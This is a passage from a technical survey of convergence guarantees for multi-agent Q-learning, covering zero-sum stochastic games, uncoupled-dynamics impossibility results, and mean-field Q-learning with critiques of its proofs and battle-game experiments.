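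qᵢ(s, a) ← qᵢ(s, a) + (α / πᵢ(a | s)) [ r + γ vᵢ(s′) − qᵢ(s, a) ],

vᵢ(s) ← vᵢ(s) + β [ Σ_b πᵢ(b | s) qᵢ(s, b) − vᵢ(s) ].

The policy πᵢ is the Boltzmann policy for the local table. The division by the action's probability comes from the individual Q-learning of Leslie and Collins. The target uses the separate estimate vᵢ(s′), whereas ordinary Q-learning uses the largest entry of the table.

Both step sizes shrink to zero, but β shrinks faster. For example, if α = n^−0.6 and β = 1/n after n visits to a state, then after 10,000 visits β is forty times smaller than α. The values then barely move while the policies adapt. With fixed values, the agents face the same one-shot game whenever they return to a state, with payoffs

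Qᵢ(s, a₁, a₂) = rᵢ(s, a₁, a₂) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) vᵢ(s′).

Individual Q-learning converges in a fixed zero-sum game, so each agent's average payoff approaches the value of the stage game. The slow update then moves vᵢ(s) toward that value. This is nearly Shapley's iteration for zero-sum stochastic games, and it is a contraction with factor γ for the same reason as the minimax-Q update.

The remaining difficulty is that each agent estimates its own values, so v₁ + v₂ need not be 0 and the stage games are not exactly zero-sum while the agents learn. Ozdaglar and colleagues sketch how to handle this for a related algorithm in which agents also see each other's actions. Let m be the largest absolute value of Q₁ + Q₂ over all states and joint actions. In an exactly zero-sum game, the sum of the two agents' best-reply payoffs falls to 0 as they learn. In a nearly zero-sum game, it falls whenever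 it is above λm, for any λ > 1, where λ is now a constant in the proof. The sum v₁ + v₂ therefore ends up between −m and about λm.

Since the targets for Q₁ + Q₂ are γ times an average of v₁ + v₂, their size is at most about γλm. If λ is also below 1/γ, m shrinks toward 0. For example, γλ = 0.945 when γ = 0.9 and λ = 1.05. As m goes to 0, each vᵢ tracks the value of its stage game with an error that also vanishes. This error takes the place of cₜ in the contraction argument, which completes the proof.

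The learners' latest estimates converge to a Nash equilibrium with probability 1. The temperature also has to fall toward 0, because a fixed temperature would lead the learners to a quantal response equilibrium instead. A learner converges to a best reply if its opponent's policy settles for some other reason.

Ozdaglar and colleagues' proof requires their algorithm to visit every state infinitely often. They point out that it does so if each state is reachable whatever the agents do, but not necessarily if reaching a state takes a particular sequence of joint actions.

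Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, bound how long a similar method takes. Their agents hold the values fixed while they learn the stage games in an inner loop, then update the values in an outer loop. The bound also applies to the last iterate, but it grows exponentially as the temperature falls, because a nearly greedy agent hardly ever tries the action that looks worse. With two actions, payoffs between −1 and 1 and a temperature of 0.1, the bound has to cover the case where an agent takes one of its actions only once in 485 million steps.

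### New guarantees in 2026

Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2026), in *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*, prove that the same algorithm converges in both classes of game. Each agent keeps an actor, which is its policy π(s), and two critics, which are a fast estimate q(s, a) and a slow estimate v(s). The critics work much as in the algorithm of Sayin and colleagues. The policy moves in small steps toward the ε-greedy response to q, at a speed between those of the two critics.

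Because ε stays fixed, the agents reach only an approximate equilibrium. If rewards are at most R in size, each agent can eventually gain at most 2εR/(1 − γ)² by deviating alone. With R = 1, γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 8, compared with a largest possible gain of 40. Reducing ε to 0.001 lowers the bound to 0.8. The result holds for the last iterate with probability 1, for two agents with opposed rewards or any number of agents with identical rewards.

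Identical rewards need a different proof, because a stage game can have several equilibria with different values and the update need not be a contraction. Donmez and colleagues show that the values eventually stop falling by more than a vanishing amount. Since the values are also bounded, they converge. This argument needs ε-greedy responses. An agent that explores at rate ε cannot lower its average payoff by moving toward its ε-greedy response, but it can by moving toward a Boltzmann response. For example, if two actions have values 1 and 0 and the temperature is 1, the Boltzmann policy takes the better action 73% of the time, so moving toward it from a policy that takes that action 90% of the time lowers the average payoff.

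The theorem doesn't specify which equilibrium the agents reach, so two agents in the earlier example might still settle on B. It also requires that every joint action can lead from any state to any other in a single step. The grid with crates violates this condition, because an agent moves at most one cell per step.

*Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* has agents send each other one-bit signals, with the aim of reaching the best equilibrium. The agents try random deterministic policies, and each estimates its own return and the return of its best reply. An agent whose policy falls short of its best reply by more than its tolerance signals "discontent". Otherwise it signals "content" with a probability that rises with its own return. The agents then adopt the joint policy that occurred most often when everyone was content.

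In the example with payoffs of 10 and 5, suppose a satisfied agent signals content with probability 0.8^(10 − u), where u is its payoff. When both choose A, both always signal content. When both choose B, each signals content with probability 0.33, so both do with probability 0.11. They therefore record the better equilibrium about nine times as often as the worse one, and they never record a mismatch if their estimates are accurate.

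The method works in general stochastic games if the tolerances are large enough for a deterministic approximate equilibrium to exist. Apart from approximation errors, the expected total welfare lost compared with the best such equilibrium is guaranteed to grow at most logarithmically with time, so the average loss per step tends to 0. But the number of policies to try is enormous. With ten states and six actions, each agent has about 60 million deterministic policies, and two agents have about 3.7 quadrillion joint policies.

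Etesami (2026), in *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains*, studies games in which each player has its own state that changes only through its own actions. Rewards may depend on everyone's states and actions. Each player observes only its own state, action and reward, which is less than the independent learners discussed so far observe. Players maximize average reward per step instead of discounted reward.

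For each player, the algorithm tracks the long-run share of time spent in each combination of state and action. If the other players' shares are fixed, a player's average reward is linear in its own shares, so the stochastic game becomes a one-shot game over these shares. Each player updates its shares after every step by mirror descent, a gradient method that can keep probabilities valid, and the players don't need common phases. The learning time depends on the size of each player's own state space. With twenty players and 100 local states each, each player has to cover 100 states instead of 10⁴⁰ joint states.

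For arbitrary rewards, Etesami proves convergence only for the average of past play, which approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed policy while the others kept playing as they did. The error shrinks like 1/√T over T steps, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about four times as many steps. The latest policies converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium under an extra condition called variational stability, which roughly requires that the players' incentives, taken together, always point toward one equilibrium.

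| Work | Games | Learning rule | End point | What converges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arslan and Yüksel | Weakly acyclic | Q-learning in phases with fixed policies | Deterministic Nash equilibrium | Latest baseline policies |
| Sayin and colleagues | Two-player zero-sum | Q-learning with slower value estimates | Nash equilibrium | Latest estimates and policies |
| Donmez and colleagues | Two-player zero-sum, or identical rewards | Actor with a fast and a slow critic | Approximate Nash equilibrium | Latest policies |
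| *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning* | General, with large enough tolerances | Random policy search with one-bit messages | Best deterministic approximate equilibrium | Average welfare |
| Etesami | Each player controls its own state | Mirror descent | Coarse correlated equilibrium, or ε-Nash under variational stability | Average play, or latest policies under variational stability |

### Why no such rule works in every game

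All of these guarantees restrict the class of games, weaken the equilibrium or add communication. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) give a reason to expect this in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*. They call a learning rule uncoupled if the change in a player's strategy may depend on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoff function, but not on those of the other players. Independent learners have even less information, since they do not see the others' strategies.

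The theorem covers rules in which strategies change smoothly in continuous time and small deviations from the equilibrium die out exponentially. No uncoupled rule of this kind converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. The result holds whether or not the players try to improve their payoffs, because the proof uses only the restriction on information.

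One version of the proof uses three players who each choose between two options. Each wants to choose differently from the next player, and the third wants to choose differently from the first. Player i gets aᵢ for choosing the first option while the next player chooses the second, 1 for the reverse, and 0 if they choose the same. If every aᵢ is 1, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose each option half the time.

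If only player 3's payoff a₃ changes, to 1.1, then in the new equilibrium player 1 chooses the first option with probability 0.524, which makes player 3 indifferent, and the others stay at 0.5. A convergent rule must not change player 1's probability at this equilibrium. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also leave its probability unchanged at (0.524, 0.5, 0.5) in the original game, which is not an equilibrium of that game. The same argument works for every probability near 0.5, so if player 1 alone moves slightly away from the original equilibrium, it does not move back.

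By symmetry this is true of all three players. In the matrix of derivatives that describes the rule near the equilibrium, the diagonal entries measure how each player's change responds to its own deviation, so all three are 0. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, so they also add up to 0. Small deviations die out exponentially only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, which is impossible when the eigenvalues add up to 0. The rule therefore cannot converge as required.

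The theorem does not exclude convergence in special classes of games. In a two-player zero-sum game, for example, a player's own payoffs determine the opponent's, so the opponent's payoffs are not hidden. Uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibria in every game. Some rules stay close to a Nash equilibrium most of the time but keep leaving it.

The theorem also covers only rules that react to current strategies. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, by Hart and Mas-Colell, shows that random experimentation and memory of the last two periods are enough to reach a deterministic equilibrium with probability 1 whenever one exists. Arslan and Yüksel's exploration phases similarly rely on random search over a finite set of policies. The one-bit messages avoid the theorem in another way. Each message depends on the sender's payoffs, so the rule is no longer uncoupled.

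### A claim for all two-player games

The main theorem of *Partial-Information Q-Learning for General Two-Player Stochastic Games* makes the much broader claim that two agents that see the state but not each other's actions converge to a Nash equilibrium in every game with finitely many states and actions and bounded rewards. Each agent plays greedily with respect to its own Q-table and updates toward r + γ times the average Q-value under that greedy policy in the next state. This average is the largest Q-value, so the algorithm is ordinary independent Q-learning with greedy play.

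Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem does not settle whether learners that do not see each other's actions can converge to Nash equilibrium. The theorem assumes smooth dynamics, but greedy policies change abruptly, and the example with finitely many actions has three players, so we have to check the convergence proof directly.

Part of the proof is sound. If each agent's Q-table is correct given the other's policy, and each policy is greedy for its own table, the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. But the proof must also show that the agents reach such a point, and for this it assumes that the step sizes for every state-action pair have an infinite sum. This amounts to assuming that the agents visit every pair infinitely often, which greedy agents do not guarantee.

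The more serious gap is in the proof that the Q-tables converge. Each update changes the table by at most a constant times the step size, so the squared changes have a finite sum. The paper wrongly concludes from this that the table has a limit. The sequence sin(log t) changes by at most about 1/t per step, so its squared changes also have a finite sum, yet it swings between −1 and 1 forever. Convergence of the Q-tables is therefore unproved, and the rest of the proof depends on it.

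A later step in the argument has the same problem. To show that the difference between an agent's table and the values computed from the opponent's current policy shrinks, it treats those values as fixed between steps, but they change whenever the opponent's policy does. The missing term is the change in F, which vanishes only if the opponent's policy settles.

Matching pennies is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. Every step size is below 1, so the starting values always keep some weight, and for almost every starting table an agent's two entries are never equal. Each agent's greedy policy is therefore deterministic at every step. By the theorem, the policies should approach an equilibrium along some subsequence of steps, but a limit of deterministic policies is deterministic, and matching pennies has no deterministic equilibrium.

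The paper's experiments do not test this weakness well. In its randomly generated game, the second agent's reward is 80% the first agent's reward and 20% independent noise, so the agents' interests are mostly aligned. In the state whose results the paper reports, both agents end with deterministic policies. The paper also tests a neural-network version on a grid game and a simplified form of poker. The outcomes are comparable to earlier work, but the paper notes that the theorem does not cover this version.

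## Mean-field Q-learning: replacing neighbours by their average action

A Nash-Q learner needs a table entry for every joint action, while an independent learner ignores the other agents' actions. In *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018) proposed a method between these two, in which each agent learns how its rewards depend on its neighbours' average action. The fixed-radius learners build on this method and its convergence proof.

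### From joint actions to a mean action

The method assumes that agent j's Q-value is an average of terms that each involve one neighbour:

Qʲ(s, a) = (1/Nʲ) Σₖ Qʲ(s, aʲ, aᵏ),

where the sum runs over the agent's Nʲ neighbours. Each action is coded as a vector with a single 1, so if agents can lift or leave, lifting is (1, 0) and leaving is (0, 1). The mean action āʲ is the average of the neighbours' vectors. If three of four neighbours lift, it is (0.75, 0.25). Each neighbour's action equals the mean action plus a deviation δᵏ, and a Taylor expansion around the mean action gives

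Qʲ(s, a) = Qʲ(s, aʲ, āʲ) + ∇Qʲ · (1/Nʲ) Σₖ δᵏ + (1/2Nʲ) Σₖ Rᵏ.

The neighbours' deviations from their mean action sum to zero, so the middle term vanishes. Dropping the remainders Rᵏ leaves Qʲ(s, aʲ, āʲ), which depends on the neighbours only through their mean action.

Each remainder is δᵏ · H δᵏ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of Qʲ at some point between the mean action and neighbour k's action. Yang and colleagues show that each remainder lies between −2M and 2M if the gradient of Qʲ changes by at most M per unit of distance. Dropping the remainders therefore changes the Q-value by at most M. The average squared length of the deviations δᵏ is 1 − ‖āʲ‖², which tightens the bound to M(1 − ‖āʲ‖²)/2. This bound is 0 when all neighbours act alike and M/4 when they split evenly between two actions.

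Yang and colleagues argue that the remainders tend to cancel if the neighbours are similar and nearby. But cancelling requires remainders of both signs. If Qʲ curves upward everywhere in the neighbour's action, no remainder is negative and the errors add up. Suppose a neighbour contributes 1 if it lifts and 0 if it leaves, and half of the neighbours lift, so the true average is 0.5. If Qʲ interpolates between the two actions using the square of the lifting share, its value at the mean action is 0.25, whereas linear interpolation gives exactly 0.5. Linear interpolation is always possible with finitely many actions, because the game only defines values for pure actions, so the Taylor step need not cause any error.

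The split into one-neighbour terms is more restrictive, because a neighbour's contribution cannot depend on who it is or on what the other neighbours do. Suppose an agent at a crate earns 1 if at least one of its four neighbours lifts too. The split makes the value rise in equal steps with each extra helper, so its estimate is off by at least 0.375 for some number of helpers. A table with a separate entry for each mean action avoids this error, but it does not show which neighbour did what. If only one neighbour stands beside the crate, the agent earns 1 when only that neighbour lifts and 0 when only a different one does. The mean action is the same in both cases.

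In return, the table is much smaller. With twenty agents and six actions, the earlier joint-action learner stores 6²⁰ entries per state. Averaging over all nineteen other agents gives 42,504 possible mean actions and about 255,000 entries per state, and averaging over four neighbours gives 756 entries.

The neighbourhood only limits whose actions an agent averages. Each agent's Q-table and policy still use the global state s, and Yang and colleagues assume that agents observe one another's previous actions and rewards. The method therefore does not by itself handle agents with limited sight.

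### The update and a 3 by 3 example

After the agents act and arrive in state s′, agent j updates

Qʲ(s, aʲ, āʲ) ← (1 − α) Qʲ(s, aʲ, āʲ) + α [ rʲ + γ vʲ(s′) ],

vʲ(s′) = Σ_b πʲ(b | s′, āʲ) E[ Qʲ(s′, b, āʲ) ],

where the expectation averages over the mean actions that the neighbours' policies produce. The policy πʲ is a Boltzmann policy for the table entries at the given mean action. This is circular, since each agent's action depends on its neighbours' actions and theirs depend on its own. Yang and colleagues break the circle by having each agent respond to the previous mean action. *Decentralized Mean Field Games* (2021) points out that this can reduce performance, because agents reply to behaviour that is already out of date.

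In their example, nine agents on a three-by-three grid each choose up or down. The edges wrap around, so every agent has four neighbours. An agent earns −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 if 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 neighbours make the same choice. The game has no states and no future rewards, so the Q-values converge to the rewards themselves:

| Neighbours choosing up | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses up | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
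| Agent chooses down | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

At one step, an agent and all its neighbours choose down, so the agent earns 2. With α = 0.1, its Q-table entry for this case moves from 0.82 to 0.82 + 0.1 × (2 − 0.82), or about 0.94. Yang and colleagues give 0.93 and label the action "up", though only "down" earns 2 here. After 24 such updates, the entry would be within 0.1 of its limit of 2.

This example leaves out the hardest part of the convergence problem, the dependence of the targets on how other agents will behave. There is no next state, so the table converges under any policies that keep trying every combination.

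### The convergence theorem

Yang and colleagues state that in games with finitely many states, the mean-field Q-values converge to the Nash Q-values. Besides the usual step sizes, the theorem assumes:

- Agents try every state-action pair infinitely often, and rewards are bounded.
- The policies are GLIE (greedy in the limit with infinite exploration).
- In every stage game that arises during learning, the Nash equilibrium is a global optimum or a saddle point, as in Hu and Wellman's theorem for Nash-Q.

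The proof splits the error in each target into two parts:

[ r + γ v^Nash(s′) − Q\* ] + γ [ v^MF(s′) − v^Nash(s′) ].

Here Q\* is the Nash Q-value, v^Nash(s′) is the equilibrium payoff of the current stage game, and v^MF(s′) is the value the mean-field learner uses. The first bracket is the error of a Nash-Q learner, which is a contraction under Hu and Wellman's condition. The second corresponds to cₜ in Singh and colleagues' lemma, so the proof requires the mean-field value to approach the Nash value.

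Yang and colleagues show this using three facts: the agents are alike, all qualifying equilibria of a stage game have the same payoffs, and the Boltzmann policy is a contraction by their Proposition 1. The equal payoffs help only if the agents play one of those equilibria, so the argument depends heavily on the proposition.

### The contraction needs a high temperature

Proposition 1 requires a "sufficiently low temperature β". But β multiplies the Q-values in the policy, so it is an inverse temperature, and a low β means a high temperature. The proof confirms that the temperature must be high. For two actions, it gives a contraction factor of K/(2T), where T is the temperature and K bounds how much the Q-value can change with the agent's own action. The map is therefore a contraction only if T > K/2.

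At such temperatures, an agent with two actions never takes the better one more than 88% of the time, because the two actions' values differ by at most K, which is less than 2T. GLIE requires T to fall to 0, so the contraction condition eventually fails unless the gaps between action values also shrink to 0. The proof therefore cannot use both the contraction and the greedy limit.

The proposition also compares different actions of one agent at the same mean action, so it does not cover the feedback between agents. In the three-by-three example, this feedback is easy to calculate. If every agent chooses up with probability x, up is worth 8x − 4 more than down, so the Boltzmann response is

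x ← 1 / (1 + exp(−(8x − 4)/T)).

For T > 2, the only fixed point is x = 0.5, where agents choose at random and earn 0 on average instead of the 2 they would earn by coordinating. At T = 1 there are also stable fixed points near 0.98 and 0.02, so the agents coordinate, but the outcome depends on where they start. Yang and colleagues found a similar change in an experiment on the Ising model of magnetism, with 400 agents on a grid. Their learners matched a standard simulation, including a transition near T = 1.2 from aligned to disordered choices.

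### The greedy limit does not give the Nash value

Without the contraction, the mean-field value need not approach the Nash value, as matching pennies shows. Suppose two agents play the game forever with γ = 0.9, and each is the other's only neighbour. The mean action is then the other agent's action, so the approximation is exact. The two rewards always sum to 1. If corresponding entries in the two Q-tables initially sum to 10, the updates preserve that sum, so every stage game has a saddle point and the theorem's condition holds.

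In equilibrium the matcher earns 0.5 per step, for a discounted total of 0.5/0.1 = 5. Its Nash Q-value is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 when the coins match and 4.5 when they differ. If the tables converged to these values, a greedy matcher would copy the other agent's last coin, and the other agent would show the opposite of the matcher's last coin. After both show heads, the matcher would show heads and the other tails, which is worth 4.5 to the matcher. The target for "both heads" would therefore tend to 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05, so that entry cannot converge to 5.5.

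The theorem is therefore false as stated. Letting the agents revise their replies several times before each step does not help, because each round of greedy replies gives one definite outcome, worth 4.5 or 5.5 to the matcher, while the Nash value is 5.

Shared rewards can cause the same failure. In the earlier game where both agents get 10 for choosing A together, 5 for choosing B together and 0 otherwise, the global optimum has a Nash value of 100 with γ = 0.9. The Nash Q-value of "both B" is 5 + 0.9 × 100 = 95, and that of a mismatch is 90. Greedy agents that have just played B would therefore both play B again. The target for "both B" is then 5 + 0.9 × 95 = 90.5 instead of 95. Nash-Q learners avoid this because they compute the global optimum and update with its payoffs, whereas mean-field learners only respond to each other's last actions. (This game is a counterexample only if the theorem's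 condition allows other equilibria alongside the global optimum, as Hu and Wellman's does. Matching pennies has a single equilibrium, so it is a counterexample either way.)

The proof's missing step holds in some games. If each agent has one clearly best action in every stage game, whatever its neighbours do, greedy agents play the equilibrium and cₜ vanishes.

In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the method performed well without this guarantee. In a task where agents must choose numbers whose sum is close to a target, all the methods did well with 100 agents, but only the mean-field methods learned with 500 and 1,000. Mean-field Q-learners also beat independent Q-learners in battles of 64 against 64. But the experiments measured reward and wins, not how much an agent could gain by deviating.

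### Several types of agents

Averaging over agents with different goals can hide important differences between them. In *Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian, Poupart and colleagues (2020) sort the neighbours into types and keep a separate mean action for each type. If the Q-function splits into terms that each involve one neighbour of each type, and its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, the approximation error is at most Lε/2, where ε bounds the average distance between an agent's action and the mean action of its type.

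Suppose half of an agent's neighbours always lift and the other half always leave. With a single type, the mean action is (0.5, 0.5), each neighbour is 0.71 away from it, and the bound is 0.35L. With two types, one for each half, the bound is 0. More types improve the approximation but enlarge the table, and with one type per agent, the method uses joint actions again.

Their convergence theorem is weaker than that of Yang and colleagues, because it only guarantees that the Q-values end up no more than D − S below the Nash Q-values. Here D = Lε/2, and S is a constant that depends on the step size and on quantities from inside the proof. The theorem does not limit how far the learned values can rise above the Nash values. A bound smaller than D is implausible in general, because constant errors in next-state values can build up to much larger ones in the Q-values, as in the earlier one-state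 example.

Subramanian, Poupart and colleagues also rely on Yang and colleagues' claim that cₜ vanishes without proving it again, so the gap remains. The matching-pennies example still applies unchanged with two agents, because the mean action is then exactly the other agent's action and ε is 0.

In an experimental battle between four teams of 72 agents, with each team trained by a different algorithm, the multi-type learners won 60% of 1,000 games. The teams had different favourite opponents, which a single mean action cannot capture. When the types are unknown, the algorithm groups agents by their recent actions.

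### What researchers have proved for very large populations

Related work has complete convergence proofs for a different model, the mean-field game, which replaces the other agents with an infinite population of identical agents, described by a distribution μ over their states and sometimes their actions. In equilibrium, each agent's policy is optimal given μ, and μ is the distribution that results when every agent follows that policy. No single agent affects μ, whereas in the grid example each of an agent's four neighbours affects its reward.

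In *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cui and Koeppl (2021) prove that an equilibrium of this kind is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the finite game if there are enough agents, the number of steps is fixed, and rewards and transitions are continuous. Each agent's policy depends only on its own state and the time, because an infinite population evolves predictably and observing the other agents would add no information.

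A natural algorithm is to fix the population distribution μ, learn the best policy by Q-learning, compute the μ that this policy produces, and repeat. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Mean-Field Games*, tried this on simulated advertising auctions. With greedy policies, μ kept fluctuating even with 10,000 Q-learning steps per round.

An example by Cui and Koeppl shows why. Agents choose left or right, and each pays a penalty equal to the share of agents on its side. The only equilibrium share is 50%. If 60% go left, the best reply is to go right, so everyone does. The best reply is then to go left, and the population keeps switching sides forever. Cui and Koeppl prove that whenever agents choose from a finite set of policies, as greedy agents do, the map from one μ to the next is either constant or not Lipschitz, meaning that no fixed factor limits how much it magnifies small changes.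 The map is therefore a contraction only if it is constant.

This undermines the main theorem of Guo and colleagues, which assumes that d₁d₂ + d₃ < 1. The constant d₁ limits how much the optimal policy can change with the population, and d₂ and d₃ limit how much the next population can change with the policy and the current population. For greedy agents that split ties evenly, a finite d₁ means that the optimal policy never changes with the population, so there is nothing strategic to learn. In *Q-Learning in Regularized Mean-field Games*, Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2020) also object to simply assuming contraction, because it is hard to establish.

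Guo and colleagues propose an algorithm that uses a Boltzmann policy and rounds the population distribution to a finite grid. In the auctions, they measured how much an agent could gain by deviating, relative to the value of its best reply. With 20 agents, the average gain was 0.220 for independent learners, 0.101 for mean-field Q-learning and 0.065 for their algorithm. As the number of agents grew, the gain rose significantly for the first two methods and fell for their algorithm. This is more direct evidence about equilibrium than battle wins, but it comes from a game with identical agents, which suits their algorithm.

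Random choice can restore the contraction. In the left-right example, if a share x goes left, the next share under a Boltzmann policy is 1/(1 + exp((2x − 1)/T)). At T = 1, starting with everyone on the left, the share falls to 27%, then moves to 61%, 44% and 53%, and settles at 50%. At T = 0.1, starting from 60%, it falls to 12%, rises above 99%, then drops almost to 0. The iteration is a contraction when T is above 0.5.

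Cui and Koeppl prove two general results. At a high enough temperature, the iteration converges. As the temperature falls to 0 and the number of agents grows, the resulting equilibria become Nash equilibria. They note that the temperature cannot be both high and near 0, so a good solution depends on whether the iteration still converges at a low temperature, as it often did in their experiments. The proof by Yang and colleagues has the same conflict. In the left-right example the fixed point is 50% at any temperature, but in less symmetric games a high temperature moves it away from the Nash equilibrium. *Learning in Mean Field Games* (2022) reports a test in which agents spread out over four rooms. A Boltzmann-based method never fully converged in that test because its policy could not represent the Nash policy.

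Anahtarci and colleagues prove convergence by adding a reward for randomness, such as entropy, with weight ρ. Their condition is

(3K/2) (1 + L / (ρ (1 − γK/2)(1 − γ))) < 1.

L limits how much rewards change with the state, action and population, and K does the same for next-state probabilities. With K = 0.4, L = 1 and γ = 0.9, ρ must exceed 18. With two actions, agents then take the better one at most 53% of the time, so they play almost at random. K must also be below 2/3 for any ρ, which rules out movement on a grid. Agents in opposite corners have no possible next cell in common, so K is at least 2.

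In *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion*, Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues (2026) prove convergence under similar conditions for agents that maximize average reward per step. The temperature must exceed an explicit threshold, and the next-state distributions of all state-action pairs must share some minimum part. Movement on a grid again violates the second condition. Like Guo and colleagues and Anahtarci and colleagues, they assume a simulator that can return samples for any population distribution, whereas agents in a running game have only the population they are part of. They cite results that avoid a simulator, including one for a finite number of independent learners.

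Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, show that some such conditions are unavoidable. If rewards and transitions are merely Lipschitz in the population distribution, computing a mean-field equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard in general as computing a Nash equilibrium of a game with many players. The mean-field equilibrium can also be a poor approximation to an equilibrium of the finite game. In some games with H steps, an agent's gain from deviating stays proportional to H unless the number of agents is exponential in H. For stationary equilibria with discounting, in the worst case the gain shrinks no faster than N^(−log₂(1/γ)), where N is the number of agents. With γ = 0.95, halving the gain would take about 12,000 times as many agents. If the population's evolution never magnifies differences between two distributions,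 the gain shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, and halving it takes at most about four times as many.

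## Q-learning with a fixed observation radius: the algorithm and its tests

Mean-field Q-learning needs the global state and the average action of the other agents, both of which an agent with a fixed observation radius lacks. Subramanian and colleagues replace the state with the agent's own observation, and the average action with an estimate based on the neighbours the agent can see.

### Estimating the mean action

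Let θ = (θ₁, …, θ_L) be the shares of agents that take each of the L actions. The agent does not know θ, so it keeps a belief about it in the form of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of shares that add up to 1. The parameters η₁, …, η_L of this distribution work like counts. If the agent sees c₁ neighbours take the first action, c₂ take the second and so on, Bayes' rule adds these numbers to the parameters:

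Dʲ(θ) ∝ θ₁^(η₁ − 1 + c₁) · … · θ_L^(η_L − 1 + c_L).

The agent then draws S samples from this distribution and averages them to get its estimate ãʲ of the mean action. The rest is mean-field Q-learning with the observation oʲ in place of the state:

Qʲ(oʲ, aʲ, ãʲ) ← (1 − α) Qʲ(oʲ, aʲ, ãʲ) + α [ rʲ + γ vʲ(o′) ],

vʲ(o′) = Σ_b πʲ(b | o′, ãʲ) Qʲ(o′, b, ãʲ).

As in mean-field Q-learning, πʲ is a Boltzmann policy, and the agent responds to the estimate from the previous step. (The paper prints the policy with a minus sign before β, which would make the worst action the likeliest, so the sign is presumably a slip.)

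Suppose the actions are lift, move and stay, and the prior parameters are (1, 1, 1). An agent sees seven others, of whom four lift, two move and one stays. The parameters become (5, 3, 2), so the mean of the belief is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). In a single sample, the share of lifters typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.15. The average of 100 samples typically differs by about 0.015, so the estimate might be (0.51, 0.29, 0.20).

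Suppose the old entry for lifting at this estimate is 0.50, the reward is 0, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. If the entries for the next observation are 1.0, 0.5 and 0, and β = 2, the agent chooses the three actions with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The next observation is worth 0.79, so the bracket equals 0.71 and the entry moves to 0.52.

### What the belief adds to a plain average

A mean-field learner that averaged the same seven neighbours would get (0.57, 0.29, 0.14). The prior pulls the belief toward equal shares, and drawing more samples does not remove this effect. Because of the prior, the estimate also depends on how many neighbours the agent sees. With one visible neighbour, who lifts, the belief's mean is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and with seven who all lift it is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The plain average is (1, 0, 0) in both cases.

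The prior matters more when there are many actions. In the paper's battle games, each agent has 21 actions and sees about seven others. With a prior of 1 per action, the prior would count about three times as much as the observations in the agent's belief.

The prior's influence also depends on whether the counts accumulate across steps, and the paper's description allows either reading. Its pseudocode sets the Dirichlet parameters once, before training, and updates them at every step. If the counts carry over, an agent that sees seven neighbours per step has about 700 counts after 100 steps, so the next seven actions shift its belief by at most about 1%. If the agent returns to the prior at each step, it updates its belief using only the current step's observations.

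Subramanian and colleagues sample from the belief instead of using its mean, because the added noise helps agents explore and escape poor strategies. For this reason they warn against taking too many samples, although a large number is better according to their theorem about the distance from the Nash Q-values. All the games use 100 samples, so the results don't separate the contributions of the noise and the prior to any advantage.

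The estimate can be any list of shares, so an agent almost never sees the same one twice, and a Q-table has to round it. Rounding to tenths gives 66 possible estimates for three actions but about 30 million for 21 actions. Subramanian and colleagues use neural networks instead of tables in the battle games.

The belief is calculated as if the visible agents were a random sample of all agents, but they are the nearest ones. If soldiers at the front attack while those behind them march, an agent at the front will overestimate how many are attacking. This error is harmless if only nearby agents affect the agent's rewards.

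*Partially Observable Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Graph-Attention* makes a different objection. In its battle example, the Dirichlet distribution gives probabilities of 0.42 for moving down and 0.31 for moving up. The paper concludes that the agent would follow the majority down, although moving up would help to surround the enemy. This misreads the method, because the shares describe what the neighbours do and the agent still chooses its own action by its Q-values. The objection is partly sound, though, because an average does not record which neighbour did what. The paper's own algorithm learns which neighbours matter most and averages over those, and it outperformed the earlier methods for limited sight on three tasks.

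Subramanian and colleagues also adapt their algorithm to a setting where an agent at distance d is visible with probability e^(−d), which is 37% at distance 1 and 5% at distance 3. The agent keeps a second belief, about how far away other agents tend to be, and its Q-function takes a number sampled from that belief as an extra input.

### Three games against other learners

The main experiments use MAgent, a platform for grid games with many agents. Agents can make 13 different moves and attack any of the eight neighbouring cells. They observe the position, health and team of each visible agent, up to the 20 closest. All agents on a team share one neural network, but each acts on its own observation. The discount factor is 0.95.

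In Multibattle, two teams of 25 agents fight for up to 500 steps. Agents see others up to 6 units away, so each sees 6 to 8 of the 50 agents on average. An agent earns 200 for a kill and 0.2 for a successful attack, and it loses 0.1 for attacking an empty cell and 0.005 per step. Battle-Gathering adds food worth 80 and cuts the reward for a kill to 5. Every agent can see all the food, at any distance. In Predator-Prey, 20 slow, strong predators hunt 40 faster prey. The observation radius is 7 for predators and 6 for prey.

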